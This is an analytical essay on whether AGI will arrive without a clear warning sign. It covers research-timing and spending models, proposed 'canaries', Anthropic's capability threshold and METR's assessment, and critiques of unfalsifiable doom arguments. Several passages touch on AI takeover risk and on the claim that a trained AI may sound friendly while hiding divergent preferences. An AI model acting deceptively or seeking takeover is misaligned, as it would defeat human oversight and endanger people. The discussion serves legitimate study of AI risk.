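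This comes close to the signal that Yudkowsky challenged people to describe, but Hanson didn't name the result that would trigger it or estimate how many years it would leave. Until someone does, Hanson's plan has the same weakness as waiting for an alarm. He and Yudkowsky still agree that some people should already be working on the problem, though they disagree about how many.

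## How much work is worth doing early, and of what kind?

The advice to start now leaves open how much work to do and what kind. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord addressed this in 2014, three years before Yudkowsky's essay, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or some other permanent disaster. Ord argued that an hour of work on such a risk can be worth far more at one time than at another, and that the best time depends on the kind of work.

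### What gains from waiting and what doesn't

Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. Suppose a researcher spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk was more important, that regulation would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway. If she had started later, she would have had a better idea of what to work on.

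He sets four effects against this, all of which favour early work:

- Course setting means finding out whether a movement is heading the right way. If it is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, it wastes less effort the sooner somebody notices.
- Self-improvement pays off for longer when it comes early. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end.
- Growth compounds. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
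- Serial depth matters when each stage of a job has to wait for the one before, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure of this effect, because examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

He thought it quite plausible that nearsightedness made specific research in 2014 worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He thought early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as later work. He had no data for either figure. Experts surveyed at the time gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, so he expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. He advised people to spend the next decade mainly on direction, skills and recruitment, and to leave most of the specific research until afterwards.

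In 2017, by contrast, Yudkowsky directed his readers to three technical research agendas. Someone could have accepted everything he wrote about alarms, agreed that it was time to start, and recruited students instead.

Some readers of Ord's essay defended early research. One argued that a movement needs real research to attract researchers, since people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk. The reader also thought that concrete work teaches things that planning can't, and that people may lose interest if they put it off. Ord had partly allowed for this by accepting that some early research might be needed to find out whether a risk was credible, or to make the subject respectable enough for universities to take up.

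The decade he was planning for is over. Nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait now that researchers can study powerful AI systems directly, but it is still a reason. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer guessed that if AGI did not arrive until 2050, only 1% to 30% of the research on the language models of their day would still be useful.

### Broad timelines

Ord returned to the problem of timing in March 2026 in *Broad Timelines*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the pace of science and technology, which is a higher bar than AGI. His median date is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, so he sees a 10% chance that it arrives by about 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after about 2126.

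He thinks everyone's range should be roughly this wide, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow one. Even forecasters known for early dates, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, have wide ranges.

Ord warns against using this uncertainty to choose whichever date is most convenient, on the grounds that experts consider it possible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it won't. A fundraiser who always cites the earliest credible date makes the same mistake, although Ord doesn't mention that case.

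Ord says that the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away before transformative AI is upon us, and that anyone who waits until then will have only crude and hasty responses left. He asserts this more than he argues for it, but recent history gives him some support. Within five years, the average prediction for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5. Although forecasters learned a great deal in that time, experts still disagree by decades.

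His figures also imply a hazard rate that averages about 4% a year for the first five years, about 7% a year from then until 2038, and about 2% a year after that. If these figures are right, delay is most dangerous over the next dozen years, and if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2038, it is probably still a long way off.

### A book that might come out too late

Ord had doubts about writing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risks, because he feared AGI might be too close. After it came out, he thought there wasn't time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

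He reckons that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and publish it, and then a year or more for readers to act on it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If the book is worth V when it takes effect in time and nothing otherwise, its expected value is 0.8V. The book is still the better choice if V is more than 1.25 times the value of the best thing he could finish right away.

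The calculation slightly overstates the book's value, because it counts the full value even if transformative AI arrives in year six, when most of its eventual readers won't have opened it. The result also depends heavily on the 1 in 5 chance of being too late. At a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, close to what the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied, a five-year project keeps 90% of its value. If the chance of being too late is one half, it keeps 50% and has to be twice as good as the quick alternative to match it. By Ord's median, a twelve-year project also keeps only half its value.

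He guesses that about half the people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results would still find it best after accounting for AI. His examples include founding a research field, finishing a PhD and rising through a government department.

Slow work has another disadvantage. Far fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so an extra person makes more difference today. Suppose the number of researchers quadruples in five years, and the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already there. A year of research now is then worth four times as much as a year in 2031. This effect is much larger than the loss of a fifth of the book's value, and Ord agrees that neglect is sometimes the larger effect.

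This favours people who can do useful research immediately over people who would need years to prepare. But a fourfold advantage would not offset the tenfold loss from nearsightedness that Ord thought plausible in 2014. Early research is worth more than later research only if researchers have a fair idea of what to work on.

### Hedging against an early date or betting on it

People hedge against early AI when they put somewhat more effort into that possibility than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. They bet on early AI when they plan as though it will come soon and put little effort into preparing for later AI. Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge more. He worries that people already working on AI risk may be betting instead of hedging, though he isn't sure, because nobody can see all their work.

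In a simple model, a movement divides its effort between preparing for early and late AI, and each doubling of effort on either case brings the same gain. If early AI has a 20% chance and success in that case counts twice as much as success in the late one, the best share of effort for the early case is (0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8), or a third, which is a hedge. To justify a 90% share, success in the early case would need to count 36 times as much as success in the late one. With a 50% chance of early AI, it would need to count only nine times as much. So people who think each other reckless may just disagree about how likely early AI is.

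Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to *Broad Timelines* that he agreed with Ord's main claim but thought most people should still focus on early dates. He gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. He also thought that early cases are riskier and easier to plan for, because less will have changed. Work aimed at an early date, he argued, usually stays useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. Another reader objected that anyone who sees an even chance of such AI within ten years should expect a 20-year project to come too late. The same follows from Ord's dates.

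Michael Dickens doubted that the field was even hedging properly. His earlier *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025) discusses dangers that would remain after alignment, such as mass unemployment and the misuse of AI. He told Ord that people were researching these problems as if they had decades, and that he had seen almost no reports on what to do if they didn't. He wanted more work on delaying AI, which would help most if AGI is close. So a field can plan for early AGI in its alignment research while assuming in all its other work that AGI is far off.

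Greenblatt's point about early cases also depends on what someone can contribute. *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note from Forethought, compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It concludes that people who can immediately do direct work on preventing an AI takeover probably achieve most in the 2027 case. Funders probably achieve more nearer 2035, because it is hard to spend billions well in a year or two. Work on making the future go better once humanity has avoided a takeover probably counts most if automation comes later still. The authors acknowledge that they might have reversed some of their estimates on a different day.

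### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer's range of 5% to 35% of capital a year comes from a model in which a single funder controls all the money for AGI safety. Each year the funder can save money, spend it on research, or spend it on influence over AI developers. Returns diminish steeply, so doubling a year's research budget produces only about 1.23 (2^0.3) times as much progress that year. This is a reason to spread spending over several years. Research and influence together make up preparedness, and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve.

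The funder then chooses the schedule that maximises ∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−dt) dt, where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t and Q(t) is the chance that AGI goes well given the preparation done by then. The discount rate d is 2% a year and mainly accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that could make the work useless.

The best average spending rates for the years 2022 to 2030 were roughly these:

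| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Moving the median date from 2030 to 2050 cuts the best spending rate to a seventh if the problem is hard, but by less than half if it is easy. The importance of choosing the right rate also varies. Compared with spending a flat 4% a year, the best schedule improved the chance of success by 39% with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but by less than 2% with a 2050 median and a hard problem.

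Cook later varied nearly all the inputs at once to find a rate that does well across many possible worlds. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year, much lower than the figures that make the model's results seem urgent. This result is rough because he ran few samples, but it is the most useful one for a funder who shares Ord's uncertainty.

The pair built a second model, which separates things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, from immediate work that soon goes out of date. If the median forecast for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the funder should use up no more than about 3% of the growing stock each year. If it is 2030, the funder should use 5% to 10%. This fits Ord's advice to build up general resources first. But Cook's guess that influence over AI developers loses half its value in under three years casts doubt on Ord's view that gains in political influence last.

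Cook wrote that he had thought about each of the model's roughly forty inputs for at least five minutes, but sometimes no more. He and Corlouer considered the model's biggest weakness to be that it largely ignores research other people would do anyway. Their starting figures also soon went out of date. They estimated AI safety funding from a total of $32.3 billion, more than half of which was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month.

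They also tested a fire alarm from which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. Six months' notice, with a tenth of the money still available to spend, raised the chance of success by 36%. A year's notice with a fifth of the money raised it by 56%. They found that a funder who expects an alarm should spend more before it, but Cook later wrote the opposite, that leaving the alarm out would probably raise spending. A reader found a mistake in how the model calculates the value of money spent after the alarm. The rates in the table assume no alarm, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

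### Requests that don't need an early date

The no-fire-alarm argument usually comes with a request to give money, help build the field or change careers.

Asking funders to give some money every year makes sense for nearly the whole range of possible AGI dates. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, a follow-up that used the same models, found that funders were spending too little even if AGI was a couple of decades away. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* adds that early donations give new organisations time to grow and show donors what works.

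The case for giving away most of one's savings within a few years depends on when AGI will arrive. In an example from *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, a donor who expected AI in five years would give 20% of her money a year, and one who expected it in ten would give 10%. A donor who thought the two dates equally likely could put half her money into each plan, giving 15% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five.

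Building a field makes most sense if AGI is not too near. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and hundreds of people now work in it. Given Ord's current forecast of when AGI will arrive, another ten-year effort to build a field would keep between 50% and 80% of its value. If AGI arrived in two years, that effort would be nearly worthless. So would outreach to schoolchildren, which Forethought gives as an example of work that suits a later arrival.

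Someone who already has the right skills can move into AI safety now and be useful whether AGI comes in 2029 or 2045, provided they can change direction as the field does. Starting a PhD is reasonable for someone who needs one first if Ord's dates are right, but riskier if Greenblatt's are. Advising a student to abandon a degree because there is no time to finish it assumes that AGI is close, and the lack of a fire alarm is no evidence of that.

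## Has anything since 2017 worked as a fire alarm?

In 2017, Yudkowsky predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that there would be no "unarguable socially accepted sign" of AGI ten, five or two years before it arrived. We can now compare that prediction with nine years of events. A sign would prove him wrong if it were beyond reasonable dispute and widely accepted, and if it showed that AGI was at most about a decade away.

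Hardly anything in public life meets that standard, and Grace doubts that any danger has ever had such an alarm. If she is right, Yudkowsky deserves little credit for predicting that AGI wouldn't have one either.

He also made a riskier prediction, that before the end it would never be clearly common knowledge that people could talk about AGI being imminent, and act on it, without looking stupid. A general change in what is respectable would be enough to prove this wrong, even if people were still arguing about the evidence.

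### How people explain milestones away

AI researchers have long complained that once a machine can do something, people stop calling it AI. Yudkowsky thought the people who did this had a point. He reasoned that if a program did something impressive in 1974, the task must have had an easy shortcut, because AI wasn't especially good then.

Suppose an observer in 1997 gives a 5% chance that AI is close to AGI, in which case a machine is sure to master chess. If AI is not close, a machine can win only by a shortcut, which she gives a 15% chance. When Deep Blue beats Kasparov, her estimate that AI is close to AGI should rise from 5% to 26%. She can correctly say that chess probably turned out to be easy, but she should also be much more worried than before.

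A sceptic who starts from the same 5% but puts the chance of a shortcut at 70% should move only to 7%. After three such victories on unrelated tasks, her estimate would be 94% and his would be 13%. Both have reasoned correctly from their assumptions, but they disagree about how often hard-looking tasks have shortcuts, and the victories alone don't show who is right. Real milestones are also related, since one new method may lie behind several of them, so even her estimate should rise more slowly than this.

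Yudkowsky is therefore right that people can reasonably dispute any single milestone. But a series of milestones can still change many people's views substantially, even if it never brings them all to agreement.

### ChatGPT and the extinction statement

Yudkowsky had dismissed one possible warning sign, a machine that seemed smart in conversation, because he thought such a machine would already be an AGI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, seemed that way to many people. One reader of his essay asked whether ChatGPT was therefore an AGI, or whether their own perception was wrong.

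When ChatGPT came out in 2022, few people concluded that AGI had arrived. They found it easier to believe that fluent conversation takes less intelligence than they had supposed, which is how Yudkowsky had expected people to react to milestones. But ChatGPT is also evidence against him, because he had equated seeming smart in conversation with being an AGI. Forecasts also shifted, with researchers surveyed after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 expecting machines to outperform people at every task 13 years sooner than those surveyed a year earlier.

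*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists other feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at Go, creating art and driving cars. Machines have since done these things, but few people took any of them as a sign that AGI was near. It also says that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as an alarm if people widely agreed that human-level reasoning would soon follow. An OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, but there was no such agreement.

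The best candidate for an alarm since 2017 is a short public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who had left Google that month over his fears about AI. Politicians responded quickly, as *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes. Less than two weeks after the statement, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and said the alarm bells were "deafening", and loudest from the developers themselves.

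Grace wrote in 2021 that an announcement of this kind would work more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo did. Her example was Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem. When a famous scientist says so, other people can repeat it without vouching for it themselves, as Guterres did.

The statement still fell short of what Yudkowsky said would never come, because it gave no date for AGI. Fisher and Severini also point out that Guterres presented the statement as the view of experts in general, when experts disagreed about whether AGI would be harmful and even whether AI was on course to transform society. Hinton himself attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said he was "mildly depressed".

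Others questioned the motives of those who were worried. Marc Andreessen, a prominent investor in AI, divided them into naive ideologues and opportunists, and counted company heads who would profit from regulation among the opportunists. Such suspicion is a serious obstacle to any alarm about AGI, because the people best placed to know that it is close mostly work for the companies building it, and anyone who prefers not to believe them can point to their financial interest. In 2024 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress that people in policy circles often treated talk of AGI as science fiction or marketing, while engineers at the big technology companies were seriously trying to build it.

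### How "long" timelines became short

Toner (2025), in her newsletter *Rising Tide*, described how far the argument about dates had moved. She recalled that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines argued there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as ten or twenty years. People with "long" timelines replied that there was no evidence it would come in the next thirty years. The bolder claim needed a lot of defending. In 2016 one writer wrote 8,500 words arguing that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was more than 10%.

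By 2025, "short timelines" and "long timelines" both referred to shorter periods than before. Toby Ord, summarising Toner's essay for Forethought, gives Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example of short timelines. In early 2025 Amodei expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ord writes that many people known for long timelines now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years. These sceptics now give roughly the same forecast that people worried about AI gave before ChatGPT.

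Suppose a funder had decided in 2017 to act as soon as the sceptics put AGI within twenty years. Many of them have since done so, but she might easily have missed it, because people mostly compare their views with what others think at the time. As everyone's timelines shortened, one group still told another that it was getting ahead of the evidence, so the debate sounded much the same as before.

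The shift also didn't reach everybody, so short timelines did not become common knowledge. A commenter on *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a forum page that reproduced the opening of Toner's essay, objected that timelines had shortened only among people in technology circles. The commenter wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them. The physicists laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes".

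Yudkowsky expected talk of AGI being ten or fifteen years away to become respectable only in the "last couple of years or months" before AGI, if at all. By early 2025, such talk was acceptable in many places. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2035, he will have been wrong about how late such talk becomes respectable.

### A claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in which four researchers, two of them philosophers, argued that by reasonable standards it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they weighed three grades of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next is expert performance, such as Olympiad gold medals and problems at doctoral level, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve.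 They concluded that leading language models had reached the first two grades and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

People immediately disputed the claim that AGI had arrived, even though AGI itself ought to be unarguable if any sign could be. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, wrote that AGI was here "if we squint" and traced the claim to functionalism, a theory of mind that he says has influenced thinking about AI since Alan Turing.

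Philosophers raised more basic objections in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*:

- Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without being intelligent, so good answers can't be enough.
- Will Conner thought the commentary had dealt too quickly with the idea that general intelligence requires forming goals of one's own.
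- Daniel Story noticed that it defined AGI by the tasks humans can do, then dismissed as human-centred bias the objection that some of those tasks involve moving a body.

At least one philosopher there found the piece fairly convincing.

Better AI will not settle all of this, because Maudlin's look-up table is an objection to inferring intelligence from any level of performance, even that of a machine that ran a government.

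Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no fire alarm other than "an actual running AGI", which assumes that people would recognise one. The dispute suggests that they might not. If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI has already arrived, and most people either disagree or haven't noticed. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley see a clear edge, but as they climb they meet only a thickening haze and can't say when they entered the cloud. He sets a higher bar for AGI than the Nature commentary does, but he accepts that things are "already getting a bit misty".

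He would rather watch for effects on the world, such as AI leaving half of all people permanently unemployable. Such effects would be much harder to dispute, but they would come too late for anyone who wanted time to prepare.

### Can institutions respond to stronger signs?

Yudkowsky thinks even a strong sign would not help much, because of what he calls the law of continued failure. He argues that a civilisation able to correct itself after a disaster would have been able to avoid the mistake that led to it. People who make many mistakes at once don't recognise them as mistakes, so a shock can't simply make them reason correctly. He makes an exception for institutions that do nearly everything right and fail at only one or two steps.

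He mentions experiments in which offering people money for accuracy made them less overconfident and less politically biased. He stresses that the money only reduced these faults, and that "a lot being at stake" is a much vaguer incentive than cash. This is fair, but Grace's account of slowly rising concern requires only a partial improvement, while the law holds only if institutions stay about as bad as they were.

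The US government provides a rough test. In 2016 its technology committee advised that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

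The accord's title makes it look more like an alarm than it is. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that an executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for AI in general. The title was therefore not official confirmation that machines were about to surpass humanity.

The strongest form of the law, that institutions which ignore weak signs will go on ignoring stronger ones, looks wrong, because a government that had set the subject aside ten years earlier was now asking for auditors. A milder form, that such institutions will mishandle the stronger signs, could still be true. Voluntary commitments may be far too little, and Yudkowsky could cite them as an example of mishandling. But he never said what a competent response would be, and without that standard he could call almost any response a failure.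 The law is useful as a warning against assuming that somebody will sort things out later, but it is too vague to score as a forecast.

### Alarms that people build

Yudkowsky was looking for an event that would convince everyone by itself. Grace replies that even real fire alarms don't do that. Somebody designed them to make a very loud noise when there is a small amount of smoke, and other people made rules about what to do when they sound. She suspects we would be slower to run outside if fire alarms were natural objects we had discovered. On this view, AI has no fire alarm because nobody has built one. She suggests, not very seriously, that sirens should sound from every building when GPT-7 is reached, and continue until the responsible authorities have checked that the situation is safe.

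Her more practical idea is to commit in advance. People can say that they aren't worried about the smoke but will leave if the alarm goes off. This makes them look only slightly nervous and gives them a reason to leave later that doesn't depend on how brave they feel. People who write safety rules long before an emergency, and far from it, have the same freedom to be cautious. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay similarly proposed picking a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI and training people to change what they do when it happens, as schools do with fire drills.

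An authority's alarm can be false, just as a dormitory fire alarm can go off for burnt toast. Grace sees no reason to expect such an alarm to track the danger better than ordinary people's guesses. An alarm also needs an agreed response. When a fire bell rings, everyone knows to go outside. But if a foreign nation attacked an ally, Grace points out, everyone might agree that it was time to act, and some would still want a serious discussion while others wanted to flee abroad or use nuclear weapons. People who agreed that it was time to act on AI could split in the same way. Declaring an emergency doesn't create an agreed response, so a 2022 post that urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to pull the "fire alarm" could at most have started an argument about what to do.

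### Canaries

Oren Etzioni, who had polled AI researchers in 2016, tried in early 2020 to name the warning signs. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, an online post, reprints his article with a critic's replies. Etzioni rejected victories at games, because he thought the credit belonged to the human engineers. He also rejected the full Turing test, because a machine that passed it would already have reached human level. He proposed four earlier signs:

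- a program that frames its own learning problems, as a person does when she decides to learn to drive
- cars that drive as well as people do
- AI doctors that can interview patients and deal with complications, as well as read scans
- limited versions of the Turing test, such as an assistant like Alexa holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

Chatbots have passed the conversation test, one of the "canaries" Etzioni proposed as warning signs of AGI. He wrote that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. His critic agreed that several of the canaries would be real signs, but argued that if they collapse when AGI is close, there may not be much time left. Writing in early 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading, the critic compared Etzioni's plan to funding disease control only after a local outbreak has begun to spread.

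Etzioni ended his article by calling talk of AI doom a distraction from existing issues such as employment and discrimination in credit scoring. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017 that heads of research groups would keep writing articles like this, and had named biased loan approvals as the problem they would rather discuss.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a method for finding canaries to replace one person's list. They note that surveys asking when AGI will come don't reveal why experts disagree or what would change their minds. Their method starts by asking specialists what still limits today's machines. They advise against asking machine learning researchers to name the milestones on the way to human-level AI, because that lies outside those researchers' expertise. They recommend asking them about the limits of the methods they use every day, and asking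 psychologists which human abilities machines lack.

The group then draws a map with an arrow from each ability to the others it would help make possible. An ability is a canary if it has many outgoing arrows or lies on the only route to something important.

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts to draw a trial map of the abilities AI lacks. They present three candidate canaries, or early warning signs, for human-level AI: the ability to form abstract representations whose parts can be separated and recombined, memory flexible enough to revise old interpretations when new information comes in, and the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as another person's intentions. They call the map far from definitive and admit that a warning might come only shortly before very rapid progress. They suggest that later versions estimate how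 much time each canary leaves. They also worry that a good map of what AI lacks would help people build more capable AI.

Yudkowsky predicted that if anyone proposed an alarm, the next person to try would say something completely different. Etzioni's list and Cremer and Whittlestone's, drawn up a year later, have no items in common. It would be hard to say today whether the warning signs on the later list have appeared, because "flexible memory", for example, comes with no test that a model either passes or fails. A usable alarm needs a measurement, an estimate of the lead time and somebody who has promised to respond.

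### One threshold worked through

AI developers have made promises of that kind. Their safety frameworks define in advance the levels of AI ability, called capability thresholds, at which each company has said it will take specified precautions. A threshold can work without anyone agreeing that AGI is near, as long as the company keeps its word.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that applies if the company sees AI speeding up research progress or expects it to. METR, an independent evaluator, gained access to Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted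 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

On November 10 Anthropic said it had met the threshold. In its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, it based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones.

Including expected progress lets the threshold apply earlier, but it also makes the warning easier to dispute, because a sceptic can reject the forecast. If Anthropic had waited until it was sure it had observed the acceleration, the sign would have been firmer, but there would have been less time to act on it. Every alarm for AGI faces this trade-off, because signs that leave plenty of time tend to rest on predictions, which people can always dispute. This explains a good deal of why Yudkowsky's forecast has held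 up.

Outsiders had other reasons for doubt. They could not examine the redacted evidence, and they read about the threshold in a document written for investors, who tend to like fast progress. Securities law punishes false statements in such filings, which is some reason to believe the document, but a notice in a share prospectus is far from a public alarm.

Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The two announcements came twenty days apart, but that doesn't show that the threshold caused the delay.

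The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. If dangerous capabilities had a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, three more days would raise the chance of finishing a safety project in time by about 0.04 percentage points. This figure excludes any progress Anthropic makes on security and alignment during the six weeks, which may well be worth more than the extra days.

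So people can build alarms, and at least one company has said that its own has gone off. But a threshold in one company's policy commits only that company, and the company itself decides when the threshold has been met. For something closer to a fire alarm, several developers would have to share a threshold, let an outsider judge when it has been met, and agree beforehand on what they would all do.

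### Yudkowsky's picture or Grace's

Nothing since 2017 has made it common knowledge that AGI is ten, five or two years away, so Yudkowsky's main forecast has been right so far.

Yudkowsky was less right about what would happen without an alarm. He expected prestigious heads of AI groups to go on deriding the worry, and Etzioni's article fits that prediction. But in 2023 Guterres said that the developers were the loudest in raising the alarm, and in 2026 the head of a leading company delayed a model to work on safety. Yudkowsky also thought that any general panic would be a coincidence, set off by something like a Hollywood film. But the concern of 2023 followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were real advances in AI.

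Grace describes these years better. She expected the evidence, and how people handle it, to keep changing until AGI arrives. Concern would rise in steps, as people who risked embarrassment made it easier for others to do the same. That is roughly what happened between the release of ChatGPT and the White House accord. Her prediction was not bold, though, because a few years of falling concern would also have fit it. She is also not sure the process will work. She wrote that it "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", and a delay of a few days won't change her view.

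On Yudkowsky's view, people deciding when to act will feel equally uncertain every year until the end, so they have to act now or miss their chance. Grace thinks they can decide how far the evidence and other people's concern must rise before they act, and can notice when that has happened. The record since 2017 shows many changes they could have noticed.

Nobody can finish scoring the main forecast until AGI arrives, because its dates are counted back from that event. If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI was here by early 2026, the dates to check are about 2016, 2021 and 2024, and there was no accepted sign at any of them. If AGI arrives in 2028, the dates are 2018, 2023 and 2026, and the best candidate for a sign is the disputed extinction statement. If it arrives in 2040, the first date to check is 2030, so the record so far can't be used to test the forecast.

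The same is true of lead times. ChatGPT may have come six years before AGI, or thirty, and Etzioni may turn out to be right about having "ample time". Only the date of AGI can settle that, and given the argument over the Nature commentary, people may well disagree about that date too.

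## Can a claim of urgency without a date be tested?

Nobody can finish scoring Yudkowsky's forecast about alarms until AGI arrives, so critics suspect that his case for urgency can never lose. That is true of some parts of the case but not others. People who argue for an early start usually combine three claims, and different evidence would count against each:

- **AGI would be dangerous.** This becomes less likely if developers keep AI systems under control as the systems grow more powerful, especially if methods that work on weak systems go on working on strong ones. But nobody can run the full test until a system exists that could do enormous harm.
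- **AGI will arrive by a certain date.** The date can pass. Before it does, progress can stall or fall behind the forecast.
- **Work should start now.** Early research can turn out to be useless, or people who start late can catch up by spending more. MIRI's turn from research to calling for a halt suggests that its early work achieved less than it had hoped.

The claim that AGI is near and the claim that it would be dangerous can fail separately. If 2030 passes without AGI, that won't show that AGI would be harmless, and an obedient chatbot is little evidence about when AGI will come. People can also use one claim to avoid defending the other. Someone who is losing an argument about dates can start arguing about danger instead, and someone who can't prove the danger can say that there is no time to wait for proof.

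### An argument that never goes out of date

Someone could have published most of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in 1960. Experts had already misjudged flight and fission, nobody knew how many insights AGI would take, and there was no agreed signal to wait for. If AGI still hasn't arrived in 2040, someone could publish it again with few changes. The argument recommends starting now in all of those years, so AGI's absence in any of them can't refute it. It also gives no reason to think that starting was more urgent in 2017, when the essay was published, than in 1960.

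Yudkowsky comes close to accepting this when he remarks that people were saying "fifty years" sixty years ago too.

The same advice can be good every year. Engineers in a city on a fault line always say that an earthquake could come without warning and that buildings should be ready for it, and a quiet decade doesn't prove them wrong. But they can estimate from records of past earthquakes roughly how often to expect one and how much to spend on preparing. There are no such records for AGI. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared AGI to an alien invasion, for which the space industry has no alarm because nobody has seen a spaceship.

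So the objection succeeds against anyone who uses the lack of an alarm alone to show that work is urgent, but not against someone who also estimates how likely AGI is each year, because that estimate is a prediction.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the best-known recent version of the charge, concerns the danger of AI rather than when it will arrive. It criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett and Besiroglu had lost a bet in 2023 because AI had progressed faster than they expected. All three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, and they begin the paper by acknowledging critics who say the company's work will destroy the world.

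Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very different from ours and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about weaker systems, not proof from an existing superintelligence, since the theory is about how training works and developers train AIs every day. They write that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" without such predictions.

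In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues also object to this, replying that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everybody, but that this is implausible without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we have long experience of what motivates coworkers who bake and very little of what motivates AIs.

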